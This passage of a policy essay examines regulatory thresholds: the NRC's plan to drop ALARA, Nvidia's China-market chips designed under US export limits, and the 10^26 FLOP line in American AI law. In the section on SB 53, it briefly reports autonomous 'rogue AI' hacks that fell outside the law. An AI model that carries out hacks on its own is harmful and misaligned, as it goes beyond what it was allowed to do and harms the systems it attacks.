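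Its main complaint about ALARA is that the duty has no clear stopping point, so operators cannot tell when they have done enough, inspectors can enforce it inconsistently, and companies spend heavily to avoid tiny doses. The NRC's chairman, Ho Nieh, told reporters, "We're just removing the ambiguity" (McDermott, 2026, *As Trump boosts nuclear power, regulators seek to eliminate a longstanding radiation*). The complaint is reasonable, but a price per person-rem would already give operators a stopping point without ending the duty. The expected savings are also modest, at about $9.5 million a year for the whole industry in the NRC's draft analysis, though the agency could not quantify every benefit.

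Opponents focus on how the proposal contradicts the no-threshold model. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *NRC Proposes to Weaken Radiation Protections, Putting Workers and Communities at Risk* points out that the NRC confirmed the science behind ALARA while proposing to abolish it. Under the model, cutting someone's dose from 0.9 to 0.5 mSv lowers their cancer risk as much as cutting it from 1.4 to 1.0 mSv. Yet the NRC now says that reducing doses below the public limit is not in itself necessary for public health and serves only to ensure that nobody exceeds the limit.

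McDermott also reports the NRC's view that its limits are well below the levels associated with health effects. That view is defensible for the public limit if it refers to effects that studies can detect, but it is harder to defend for workers. Someone at the American worker limit would receive 100 mSv in two years, although the bomb survivors received their doses all at once. The limits would also change somewhat, because the proposal would let workers exceed the annual limit if their doses stayed within a multi-year cap, and let operators apply for higher public limits in particular cases.

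Under the NRC's planned guidance, operators could skip the analysis for public doses below 0.25 mSv a year, and a cost-benefit analysis would be acceptable at or above that level. This would give operators a small incentive to project doses just below the threshold. An operator that projected a dose of 0.26 mSv could avoid the analysis by installing a better filter, or by assuming that the neighbours spend less time outdoors. If projections bunched just below 0.25 mSv, inspectors would have to examine the assumptions to find out whether anyone's dose had fallen.

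## Chip export limits and the chips designed to meet them

Nvidia designed the A800, H800 and H20 chips for China to fit under US export limits. They are the clearest case in AI of a company responding to a number in a rule, because the limits are exact and anyone can compare them with the chips' specifications.

Developers train large models on thousands of such chips at once, so a limit on chips restricts training before anyone counts a model's FLOP. The US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security introduced the limits to slow China's use of AI in weapons design, military planning and surveillance.

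### The test of October 2022

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022) required a licence to export a chip to China if the chip both had a processing score of 4,800 or more and could exchange at least 600 gigabytes of data a second with chips other than ordinary memory. Officials would presume that they should refuse most applications, so in practice the requirement was close to a ban.

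The processing score, which the bureau has called total processing performance (TPP) since 2023, is:

TPP = trillions of operations per second × bit length of each operation

The bit length is the number of binary digits the chip uses for each number. AI chips often work about twice as fast on 8-bit numbers as on 16-bit ones, so multiplying speed by bit length gives about the same score for both. In the bureau's example, a chip scores 4,800 if it performs 600 trillion operations a second at 8 bits or 300 trillion at 16 bits. If the scores differ, the highest one counts. Some chips can skip multiplications by zero, which lets the manufacturer advertise a higher speed, but the bureau uses the speed without this shortcut.

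The condition on data transfer matters because chips constantly exchange results during training, and slow connections leave them idle. A fast chip with slow connections is less useful for training a large model, though it may do well on smaller jobs.

### The A800 and the H800

Nvidia's A100, released in 2020, performs 312 trillion operations a second at 16 bits. Its TPP is 312 × 16, or 4,992, which is 4 percent above the limit. Its 12 links to other chips each carry 50 gigabytes a second, so the links alone reach 600. The A100 therefore met both conditions.

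The A800 has the same TPP as the A100 but uses only eight links, which carry 400 gigabytes a second. A chip had to meet both conditions to need a licence, so Nvidia could sell the A800 in China without one. It then made the same change to the H100, the A100's successor, and called the result the H800.

| Chip | TPP | Links to other chips (gigabytes a second) | Licence needed for China in 2022? |
|---|---|---|---|
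| A100 | 4,992 | 600 | Yes |
| A800 | 4,992 | 400 | No |
| H100 | 15,832 | 900 | Yes |
| H800 | 15,832 | 400 | No |

The H800 had more than three times the processing score of the A100, yet only the A100 needed a licence.

Nvidia learned of the limits before the government published the rule. In August 2022 the government told the company by letter that it needed licences for the A100, the H100 and any later chip that roughly matched the A100 on both measures. Nvidia told investors that this put about $400 million of that quarter's expected sales at risk. In November it told reporters that the A800 was already in production and that nobody could program it to exceed the government's limit.

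### The 2023 revision and the H20

A year later, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) dropped the test's condition on data transfer and kept the existing performance threshold, as the National Law Review explains. The bureau had learned that some uncontrolled chips offered "nearly comparable" capability for training AI models. The A800 and the H800 now needed licences because of their total processing performance (TPP) alone.

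A buyer could still have got round a limit of 4,800 by combining many smaller chips, so the bureau added a second measure:

performance density = TPP ÷ area of the chip in square millimetres

Suppose a manufacturer makes a small chip with a TPP of 1,600 and an area of 200 square millimetres. Three of them together match one chip at the limit, although each is far below it. But each has a performance density of 8, so it needs a licence under the new rule, which covers any data centre chip with a TPP of at least 1,600 and a density of at least 5.92. Less powerful data centre chips went into a lower tier, where an exporter could avoid needing a licence by notifying the bureau before shipping to China.

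| TPP | Performance density | Requirement for a data centre chip sold to China |
|---|---|---|
| 4,800 or more | Any | Licence |
| 1,600 or more | 5.92 or more | Licence |
| 2,400 to just under 4,800 | 1.6 to just under 5.92 | Notification |
| 1,600 or more | 3.2 to just under 5.92 | Notification |

Nvidia's next chip for China, the H20, performs 148 trillion operations a second at 16 bits. Its TPP is 2,368, 1.3 percent below the 2,400 threshold. Its area is 814 square millimetres, which gives it a density of 2.9, below the 3.2 threshold. The H20 avoided both tiers, so Nvidia did not have to notify the bureau.

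The H20 has only about 15 percent of the H100's processing score, which makes it much worse for training. But its links to other chips are as fast as the H100's, at 900 gigabytes a second. The 2023 limits did not cover memory speed, and the H20 reads from its own memory at about 4,000 gigabytes a second, faster than the original H100. Memory speed matters most when people use a finished model, because the chip has to read the model's parameters repeatedly as it generates an answer.

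### Licensing in 2025 and 2026

In December 2023 the commerce secretary, Gina Raimondo, warned companies against redesigning chips around a limit in ways that still gave China AI capability. If they did, she said, "I'm going to control it the very next day". Nvidia nevertheless sold the H20 in China throughout 2024, and the government did not restrict it until April 2025, when it told Nvidia by letter that the company needed a licence for the H20 and for any other chip that matched its memory bandwidth or chip-to-chip bandwidth. Nvidia took a charge of $4.5 billion for H20 stock and orders. In July the company said the government had promised to grant licences, and in August President Trump said the government would receive 15 percent of the revenue.

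The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), issued in the last days of the Biden administration, would have imposed broader controls, with worldwide licensing for advanced chips and restrictions on exporting some models trained with 10^26 operations or more. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Morrison Foerster.

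In December 2025, Trump went further and announced sales to China of Nvidia's H200 and AMD's MI325X in exchange for a 25 percent fee to the government, according to an article on JD Supra. The H200 has a TPP of 15,832, the same as the H100 and nearly seven times that of the H20.

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) took effect on 15 January 2026. Exporters still need a licence for advanced computing chips, but officials now decide case by case if a chip's total processing performance (TPP) is below 21,000 and its memory bandwidth is below 6,500 gigabytes a second. They still refuse licences for more powerful chips by default. An independent American laboratory must test samples from each shipment, and the exporter must show that the sales will not delay orders from American customers.

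Two other conditions make it hard to design another chip for the Chinese market, as Nvidia did with the H20. The chip must already have been on sale in the United States when the bureau published the rule, and shipments to China may not exceed half the number shipped to American customers. If Nvidia had shipped 400,000 H200s to American customers, it could ship up to 200,000 to China. A new chip designed for China with a TPP of 20,900 would fail the first condition, and with no American sales its quota would be zero.

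The latest change deals with Chinese companies that rent computing power abroad. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), in force since 19 November 2026, requires a licence to supply advanced chips to data centres that provide "significant" computing power to companies based in China and other countries under an American arms embargo. The law firm Morrison Foerster puts this threshold at a combined total processing performance (TPP) of 12,000,000, or about 758 H200s, at one data centre or across several that work as a unit. Exporters also need licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, unless the customer is an American company that meets certain conditions. The rule also formally rescinded the 2025 worldwide framework.

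### Why Nvidia stayed under the limits

A notch in incentives explains Nvidia's choices well, because the company could freely sell a chip below the limit in a large market but could hardly sell one slightly above it there. Nvidia kept selling the A100 and the H100, with their faster links, in countries where the limits did not apply. This suggests that the limit of 600 gigabytes a second did not change its idea of how fast a chip's links should be.

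The H20 is an even better test of whether a limit keeps its influence after it is removed. While the limit on data transfer was in force, Nvidia cut its chips for China to 400 gigabytes a second. Once the bureau dropped that limit, Nvidia went straight back to 900 and cut processing speed instead. Its designs showed no lasting effect similar to the one in the laboratory labour market, where workers' wage demands stayed high after experimenters removed the minimum wage.

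Nvidia gave up more speed on the A800 than the 2022 limit required. The limit covered nearly all of a chip's connections, including the one to the server's main processor, which carries another 64 gigabytes a second on the A800. With that connection included, eleven links would have brought the total to 614, over the limit, but ten would have brought it to only 564. Nvidia used eight. It may have wanted a safety margin in case of a dispute over how to count, or eight links may have been easier to use in servers that hold eight chips.

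There are far too few chips to use the bunching measure, and a chip's closeness to a limit doesn't show which was fitted to the other. According to Introl's *BIS Reverses Course*, a blog post by a data centre company, AMD's MI325X has a TPP of 20,800, which is 1 percent below the limit of 21,000. That is about as close as the H20 was to 2,400. Nvidia designed the H20 to fit the government's limit, but AMD released the MI325X in 2024, long before the bureau published the 21,000 limit, so the government seems to have chosen that limit to fit the chip.

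### Permitted products or a defeated purpose

Nvidia's defenders can say that the chips below the limits were what the government had decided to allow. In 2022 the Bureau of Industry and Security could have banned all AI chips, but it chose two measurable conditions instead. It later described this as a "calibrated approach" that sought not to interfere unduly with commercial trade. A company cannot plan a product that takes years to develop unless it knows what it may sell, and a published limit is of little use if staying below it counts as evasion. When a commenter suggested in 2023 that companies' own compliance programmes reduced the need for more controls, the bureau replied that such programmes "are designed to follow the rules as they are written".

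Critics reply that the government wanted the limits to keep China from training advanced models with military uses, and that the H800 was very good at training models. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained its V3 model, released in December 2024, on 2,048 H800s. V3 uses 37 billion parameters for each token and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, so its training took about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, a third of the European threshold for systemic risk. But because of the H800's slower links, DeepSeek's engineers had to write special software to reduce the time that chips spent waiting for one another.

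The critics of the A800 and H800 have the better argument about the rule's purpose, because the bureau later agreed with them. In 2023 it wrote that it was acting to control chips that fell below the original limits but were "still useful for training advanced AI with military applications". This doesn't mean Nvidia broke or misread the rule. The original rule restricted only chips that met both conditions, so a company could avoid it by designing a chip that failed either one, and slowing the links reduced the chip's usefulness less than slowing the processor.

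The H20 is harder to judge, because the government has changed its mind about what the controls are for. Officials restricted the chip in April 2025, agreed to license it in July, and by January 2026 were willing to consider licensing the far more powerful H200. Under Secretary Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the bureau, said that "export controls should evolve with changes in technology" and that H200 sales would strengthen the American technology industry, according to ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Relaxes Export License Review for H200 Chips to China and Macau*. A critical forum post, *Regulations and implications of selling NVIDIA's H200 chips to China*, attributes the decision to Nvidia's "relentless lobbying". Selling the H20 made sense if the aim is to keep Chinese developers dependent on American chips, but every sale works against the aim of limiting China's total computing power.

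### Where the officials' numbers came from

Officials might also have been influenced by their own earlier numbers. The best evidence is that they kept the figure of 4,800 in 2023, even though they rewrote the formula around it and dropped the condition that had accompanied it. The new TPP limits of 2,400 and 1,600 are exactly a half and a third of 4,800. The density limit of 5.92 also looks related, since a chip with a TPP of 4,800 has that density if its area is 811 square millimetres, close to the A100's 826. This resembles the "coherent arbitrariness" that Ariely and his co-authors found in the prices people put on things.

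But officials apparently set the original limits, including 4,800, just low enough to catch the A100, a chip they wanted to stop. The August 2022 letter had described the limits as roughly equivalent to that chip. Officials still wanted to stop the A100 in 2023, and a limit of 4,800 also caught the H100 and the H800 by a wide margin. A different number would have made exporters reclassify their products for no clear benefit. The bureau said that it had worked with its technical advisers on the revision and that such limits "over time may need to be reevaluated".

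Anchoring also tends to pull later figures toward an earlier number without making them match it exactly. Researchers cannot detect that pull from the published rules, because they would need to know what the bureau's staff would have proposed if the staff had never seen 4,800.

The new limit of 21,000 is more than four times the old figure, which is evidence against a strong anchoring effect. The products were clearly chosen before the limits were set. Trump named the two chips in December, and five weeks later the bureau published limits that both chips met. Morgan Lewis' *BIS Revises Export Review Policy for Advanced AI Chips Destined for China* (2026) likewise describes the limits as roughly the level of those two chips. The bureau gave reasons for allowing the sales, but it did not show how it arrived at 21,000 or 6,500. Treating 21,000 as an expert estimate of how much processing power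 is safe to export would be reading too much into it.

The 12,000,000 threshold of November 2026 equals 2,500 chips with a TPP of 4,800. This may mean officials still think in units of the old limit, but the match is weak evidence because 12 million is a round number with many divisors. The Bureau of Industry and Security says in *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) that the rule is meant to stop companies from using data centres in third countries to get round the existing restrictions. A commenter raised this problem after the 2022 rule, and the bureau replied that it shared the concern.

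On the day the rule took effect, Morrison Foerster advised data centre operators to consider whether to separate the computing power that serves Chinese customers from the rest. It also suggested that the industry comment on the new threshold and on how the government adds up linked sites. An operator that followed this advice would be responding to a notch before it had time to get used to the figure.

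## The 10^26 compute line in United States policy

American officials have used 10^26 operations as a dividing line for large AI models since October 2023, when President Biden signed Executive Order 14110. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, but by then drafters had copied its figure into a California bill and an export rule, and California later wrote the figure into law. In December 2026 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, disclosed that most of the models it had released that year fell below the line.

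### The executive order and SB 1047

Under the order, a company training a model with more than 10^26 operations had to tell the Commerce Department about the training, its security measures and the results of its safety tests. A lower line of 10^23 applied to models trained mainly on biological sequence data, such as DNA. Companies also had to report any computing cluster that could theoretically perform 10^20 operations a second. At full speed, such a cluster would reach 10^26 operations in a million seconds, or about 12 days.

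The White House published no reasoning for these values, which were to apply only until the Commerce Department set its own. The line was about five times higher than outside estimates of the compute used to train OpenAI's GPT-4, then one of the largest models (about 2 × 10^25 FLOP), so it would have covered only the next generation of models. That may have been the aim, and a sensible one for a reporting rule. But the exact figure looks like rounding. The exponents in the order's three thresholds are 20, 23 and 26, and nothing about DNA or the design of clusters makes a factor of 1,000 the natural gap between them.

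In September 2024 the Commerce Department proposed a permanent version of the reporting rule. Officials raised the network speed in the definition of a reportable cluster from 100 to 300 gigabits a second but kept 10^26 and 10^20. They had evidently reviewed the definitions and were willing to change a number when they saw a reason.

California's SB 1047, which State Senator Scott Wiener introduced in February 2024, would have required far more than reporting. Developers of covered models would have needed a written safety protocol, a way to shut the model down and, from 2026, a yearly outside audit. Wiener's first draft covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations, as well as models that could be expected to perform about as well as one trained with that much compute in 2024. Later drafts dropped the second criterion, which would have covered efficient models trained with less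 compute, and added a requirement that a model's training compute also cost more than $100 million.

The California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* would have covered a model trained with more than 10^26 operations only if the training also cost more than $100 million. The two thresholds were close to each other at the time. An Nvidia H100 chip performs about 990 trillion operations a second at 16 bits. If a developer gets 40 percent of that speed in practice, 10^26 operations take about 70 million chip-hours, which cost $140 million at $2 an hour. At less than about $1.43 an hour, the same training run would cost less than $100 million and the bill would no longer cover it. The dollar amounts would also have risen with inflation, while the price of computing tends to fall. From 2027, a state agency would have set the compute threshold, with the old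 definition remaining in force until the agency acted.

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024.

### SB 53 and its two tests

Exactly a year later, Newsom signed Wiener's next attempt. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) defines a "frontier model" as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^26 operations, including those used for fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, a later stage of training in which developers reward a model for good answers. The bill's second test is based on company revenue rather than training cost. A company counts as a "large frontier developer" if it and its affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year.

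Three invented companies show how the tests combine:

| Largest model | Revenue last year | Main duties under SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| 9 × 10^25 operations | $2 billion | None |
| 1.1 × 10^26 operations | $400 million | Publish a short report with each new frontier model, and report serious incidents |
| 1.1 × 10^26 operations | $2 billion | The same, plus publish and follow a safety framework and summarise assessments of catastrophic risk |

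These duties apply to each model separately. If the third company also releases a model trained with 9 × 10^25 operations, it does not have to publish a report on that model, however capable it is. The maximum fine is $1 million per violation.

The Legislature said it aimed to follow the most advanced systems while sparing smaller companies behind the frontier. It gave no reason for choosing 10^26. A committee of the California State Assembly added the revenue test, set at $100 million, to avoid overburdening startups. By September 2025, according to a later Assembly analysis, legislators had raised it to $500 million to meet opponents' concerns. They had also excluded models below the compute line and removed the attorney general's power to adjust the definition by regulation.

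Legislators changed the revenue figure fivefold within months and left the compute figure alone. They may have come to regard 10^26 as settled, or nobody may have seen much to gain from disputing it, because changing the revenue test was a more direct way to exempt the companies that were complaining. Bommasani and colleagues, whose advice the governor had commissioned, had warned against relying on compute alone, and the revenue test partly addresses that concern. But revenue shows whether a company can afford to comply, not how dangerous its model is.

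Changing the compute line now requires a new law. By 1 January 2027, and every year after, California's Department of Technology must recommend whether to update the definitions. It must consider whether developers can tell before training that they will be covered, how simple the test is, and whether outsiders can verify the result. It must also consider similar thresholds elsewhere and follow any definition in federal law or regulation that is consistent with SB 53's purposes. The department said it would review only comments submitted through its form before 1 June 2026. Anthropic began recommending a lower threshold that same month and disclosed its own training compute six months later. The department can still take that into account, since the law requires it to assess recent developments.

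New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025 with the same compute line and a $100 million training cost test. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December after agreeing to amendments that brought it close to SB 53, including a $500 million revenue test. Illinois has since passed a law, and AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes all three states' laws as built around transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. Ziosi (2026) writes in *Trust but Verify* that SB 53 inspired the other two, and warns that California's early choices, such as which companies to cover, will shape how the state manages AI risks for years.

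### Copied or worked out afresh?

| Text | Compute line | Money test | Main consequence of crossing the line |
|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14110 (2023, revoked) | More than 10^26 | None | Report to the federal government |
| SB 1047 (2024, vetoed) | More than 10^26 | Training cost above $100 million | Safety protocol, shutdown capability, outside audits |
| Export framework (2025, rescinded) | 10^26 or more | None | Licence to export the model's parameters |
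| SB 53 (2025) | More than 10^26 | Revenue above $500 million for the heavier duties | Published safety framework and reports |
| RAISE Act as first passed (2025) | More than 10^26 | Training cost above $100 million | Safety protocol and incident reports |

A reporting duty and a compulsory audit have very different costs, so drafters who worked out a threshold for each would probably have reached different numbers. The wording also suggests copying. The executive order applied to models trained with "a quantity of computing power greater than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations". SB 53 uses the same words, including "integer", although developers train large models almost entirely with floating-point arithmetic.

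California's legislators did not copy the order's lower threshold for biological models, which was aimed at small, specialised systems. The export framework tied its threshold partly to the state of the technology. It exempted models whose parameters anyone could download, and also any closed model less powerful than the best of those, since restricting its export would achieve little. As open models improved, the rule would have covered fewer closed ones without being rewritten.

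Exact copying like this suggests a focal point more than anchoring. California even wrote a preference for shared definitions into law by telling its Department of Technology to align with federal ones. Some drafters may have copied the federal figure to save work, and others may have trusted it even though the White House had never explained its basis. The number became more firmly established after Trump revoked the order, much as Fisher's 0.05 outlasted his support for a fixed significance level.

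Proposals for international treaties don't cluster at 10^26. In 2025 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Californian non-profit, proposed a ban on training above 10^24 FLOP, while the physicist Anthony Aguirre proposed a cap of 10^27. The second limit is a thousand times the first, so the American line does not seem to have anchored them. The institute and Aguirre did not need to match existing law, and they disagreed about how much AI development should stop. Both chose a whole power of ten, so a match between such proposals would be weak evidence of anchoring.

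### The argument over a first filter

In 2024 the AI governance researchers Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler made the case for compute thresholds. More training compute generally makes a model more capable, and more capable models can do more harm. Training compute is also known early and is hard to keep below a threshold without giving up capability. Because large amounts of compute are expensive, a threshold automatically exempts most small companies. Heim and Koessler therefore recommended compute as a first filter to identify models that deserve a closer look, but they did not think it should determine by itself which safeguards a developer must adopt.

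Sara Hooker, a computer scientist who then led a research group at the AI company Cohere, replied the same year that the relationship between compute and risk is uncertain and changes quickly. Smaller models had repeatedly outperformed much larger ones from a year or two before because developers had better data and training methods. A model can also improve after training if it gets more time to work on each answer or can use tools. She pointed out that no model in public use met the executive order's threshold, so the order rested on a prediction that new dangers would appear at a scale nobody had reached. If governments wanted a compute threshold anyway, she preferred that they adjust it as the field changed and combine it with other measures of risk.

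As of late 2026, Hooker's warning about efficiency looks right for a fixed threshold of 10^26. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, says that much of the recent improvement came from better algorithms, and that compute has been a poorer guide to the pace of frontier progress than outsiders expected. Heim and Koessler's claim that the threshold is hard to avoid without losing capability has held up worst, because a developer with better algorithms can train a model below the threshold that is more capable than a rival's model above it.

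Their more modest recommendation, to use compute as a filter, has held up better. McCandlish still calls compute an important foundation of AI development, and a filter doesn't need to rank models accurately if it is set low enough to catch nearly all the dangerous ones. The weaknesses are the threshold American lawmakers chose and how slowly they can change it. Hooker's moving threshold would help with that, but regulators would need to know how much compute developers use, which most companies keep secret.

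Another problem is that SB 53, unlike the export controls on chips, does not adjust for bit length. If one developer trains at 8 bits for 60 days and another uses identical chips at 16 bits for the same time, the first may record 1.6 × 10^26 operations and the second 8 × 10^25, so SB 53 would cover only the first model.

### A false sense of security

In his veto message, Newsom argued that SB 1047 might lead people to believe that the state had AI under control, which would be "a false sense of security". He noted that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models, and that smaller, specialised ones might be equally or more dangerous. He also objected that it ignored whether a model was used in high-risk settings. This is the sufficiency mechanism applied to the public, who might assume that a law about large models had dealt with the danger from AI.

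Wiener replied that the veto left the companies building extremely powerful systems with no binding restrictions. People may overestimate what a partial safeguard covers, but removing it makes them safer only if they become more careful as a result, and the public can do little to protect itself from an AI company. If lawmakers had been mainly worried about small models, they could have restored the executive order's 10^23 line for biology. They could also have stated the law's limits openly, as the Legislature did in SB 53 when it declared that models from smaller companies, or from behind the frontier, might pose catastrophic risks in future and require more legislation.

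Newsom signed SB 53, which has the same compute line as SB 1047. This suggests that the line was not his main objection to SB 1047. SB 53 imposes lighter duties, though, so there is less reason to mistake it for full protection.

Events have supported half of Newsom's argument, because the compute line did leave out important risks. In *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*, Pho (2026) reported in September 2026 that SB 53 did not cover the first hacks by AI systems acting on their own. Wiener called this a mistake. However, the models that McCandlish describes are general-purpose models from a leading company, not the small, specialised systems that Newsom had in mind.

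There is still no good evidence that SB 53 made people feel safer than they should. A survey could test this by telling only some Californians about the law, then asking all of them how well the state protects them from dangerous AI. If those who were told felt more confident than the rest but couldn't say which models the law left out, Newsom would have been right about public opinion too. His administration has moved towards broader rules. The Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) announced recommendations for state standards that all AI companies would have to follow, and for a power to cap recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems design their own successors.

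### What Anthropic disclosed

On 4 December 2026 McCandlish wrote on X that "most of the Claude models we released this year" had used less than 10^26 FLOP, some considerably less, and that these included models that had advanced the frontier of AI capabilities. IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), a Chinese news story about the statement, reports that he thought outsiders had generally overestimated Anthropic's training compute. He acknowledged that publishing the information put Anthropic at a competitive disadvantage, but thought it now mattered too much to keep secret.

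The American legal definition of "frontier model" therefore no longer matched the ordinary meaning, since a model could be among the most capable in the world and still fall outside California's definition. Readers who knew only the legal term could easily have assumed that any leading model must have used more than 10^26 operations. That would be a signalling error, because they would be mistaking a drafter's definition for a fact about the technology.

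At least one informed outsider made the overestimate without any help from the law. In a comment on backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, Vladimir Nesov explains that he had guessed 3 × 10^26 FLOP for the original training of the Claude Opus 4 models. He had worked from the numbers of chips available and the profit Anthropic would need to make at its prices. After the disclosure he lowered his estimate of the model's size and of how much text it had read:

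| | Parameters used per token | Training tokens per parameter | Training compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier assumptions | 650 billion | 120 | 3.0 × 10^26 FLOP |
| Revised assumptions | 450 billion | 60 | 7.3 × 10^25 FLOP |

The last column uses the rule of six operations per parameter per token, so the revised case is 6 × (4.5 × 10^11) × (2.7 × 10^13). Modest changes to two unknown quantities moved the model's estimated compute from three times the line to about a quarter below it. SB 53 calls for the Department of Technology to prefer definitions that outsiders can verify, and on this evidence they can't verify compute unless developers publish more.

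Nesov also notes that "most" allows exceptions. Anthropic's largest models, Mythos and Fable, may well have used more than 10^26 FLOP. McCandlish gave no figure for any individual model, so nobody can say how many models, or what share of the most dangerous ones, fell just below the line.

On the same forum page, backslashN worries about what the news means for international agreements that rely on monitoring large computing clusters. If developers can train leading models with less compute than the agreements' drafters assumed, a secret project could succeed with a cluster too small to be monitored. Nesov replies that this depends on how much compute the most dangerous capabilities require. If a Fable model needed 3 × 10^26 FLOP, and better methods have since made training three times as efficient, another developer would still need 10^26 FLOP to match it.

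### Efficiency or avoidance?

Anthropic trained most of its models below 10^26, but it had much less to gain from staying there on purpose than Nvidia, which deliberately kept its chips for China below a regulatory line. SB 53 does not forbid anyone to train or sell a model above 10^26. The extra duties are mostly documents, and the law accepts a published system card, the technical report that a developer issues with a model, if it contains the required information. Leading developers were already publishing system cards voluntarily. It would be strange for a company whose sales depend on having the best model to hold back its flagship to avoid a report.

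McCandlish says that some models used far less compute than 10^26, which efficiency seems to explain more easily than avoidance of the rules. A company that needs less compute to reach a given level of ability saves money and can serve more customers with the same chips. A developer that wanted more compute but also wanted to escape the duties would train to just under the threshold. Anthropic has also asked lawmakers to lower the threshold, which would bring many of those models under the rules.

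This judgement still rests on one company's general statement. Anthropic first sold shares to the public in November 2026, at a valuation of $1.3 trillion according to *Policy can still work on short timelines* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), and investors like to hear that a company is efficient. Dated training compute totals for each model would allow a proper test. If avoidance mattered, totals should have started clustering just below 10^26 after SB 53 passed in September 2025, and the same models should have used more compute than their developers' earlier plans would predict only when they were safely below the line.

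### The dispute over 10^25

McCandlish says Anthropic described 10^26 FLOP as a starting point when it supported SB 53 in 2025. Since June 2026, Anthropic has recommended that the rules cover large developers' models from 10^25 FLOP. He argues that a threshold of 10^26 alone can miss capable models, and that it left the 2026 breach of Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models, outside the rules. He also wants regulators to consider what models can do and how fast AI is accelerating research, as well as the size of a single training run.

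The proposal reached Congress in a draft bill that Anthropic circulated and *Politico* published in October. David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, responded on X with a post titled "Is 10²⁵ FLOPs Still the Frontier?" He began by accepting that some of the ideas could be reasonable for true frontier companies but warning that the bill "will eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley" (reproduced in 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns*, 2026). On 30 November, he said that the proposed line was about one-hundredth of the 10^27 FLOP associated with leading models, and that large companies could absorb compliance costs more easily than small ones, according to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026).

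The disclosure four days later weakened the first of these points. If most of the year's Claude models used less than 10^26, they exceeded the proposed line by less than a factor of ten. A few of the largest models, at Anthropic or elsewhere, may still be near 10^27, but a rule that covered only those would miss much of the frontier.

His point about cost doesn't depend on that estimate. On the same assumptions as before, a training run of 10^25 operations costs about $14 million, which a well-funded startup can afford. Whether the rule would burden that startup depends on the test that accompanies the compute line. Under a revenue test like California's, a company with revenue below $500 million would have to provide only a short report on each model and notice of any serious incident. "Eventually" is fair, though, because computing gets cheaper and successful companies grow, so more of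 them will cross both lines every year unless Congress raises them.

McCandlish expects the lower line to affect Anthropic more than most other developers. If a rival already trains all its models above 10^26, a lower threshold adds nothing to its duties, whereas many more of Anthropic's models would be covered. This makes the proposal less self-serving than it might appear. But a threshold determines only who is covered, and critics thought the rest of Anthropic's draft was weak. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026) summarises a provision that would let the government block a model only if it posed an imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of causing more than $1 billion in damage. Anthropic took both figures unchanged from SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk but cut the compute line by 90%.

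Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, judged the draft much weaker than the FRONTIER Act, a rival bill from Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, and argued that it could make stopping a dangerous model legally harder than it is today. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, reported that Anthropic promised revisions after the criticism. In November, Trahan released an updated version of her bill that adds a category of catastrophic risk from recursive self-improvement.

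The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz worried about the draft's effect on bargaining. Anthropic's head of federal affairs had explained that the draft put the company's existing proposals into legislative language and left out some of what the company ultimately wanted. In *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, Mowshowitz (2026) replied that offering such a text as a "template or anchor" was a bad sign. Opening offers influence negotiations, even among experienced people, so a weak first draft from the company best known for safety could lower what legislators think is reasonable to ask of other companies.

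### How the old number frames the new one

People have publicly argued about 10^25 largely by comparing it with other round numbers. IT之家 explains that it is a tenth of the old threshold, and Sacks calls it a hundredth of the frontier. McCandlish's reasons support a threshold below 10^26, but they don't explain why it should be exactly ten times lower.

By a rough calculation, lawmakers might now need a threshold well under 10^25 FLOP to cover the same level of ability that the executive order would have caught in October 2023. Nesov thinks that the methods that became available in 2026 made training about three times as efficient. If efficiency had improved at that rate in each of the three years since the order, a developer could now reach the same ability with 10^26 ÷ 27, or about 3.7 × 10^24 FLOP. Anthropic's proposal would then be a move in the right direction that stopped too soon,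 as Tversky and Kahneman thought people did when they adjusted from an anchor.

The calculation depends heavily on its assumptions, though. If efficiency had only doubled each year, the answer would be 1.25 × 10^25 and Anthropic's figure would be slightly low. The European Union already uses 10^25, which gives American lawmakers a good practical reason to choose it whatever the right level is. The case that 10^26 acted as an anchor is therefore plausible but weak.

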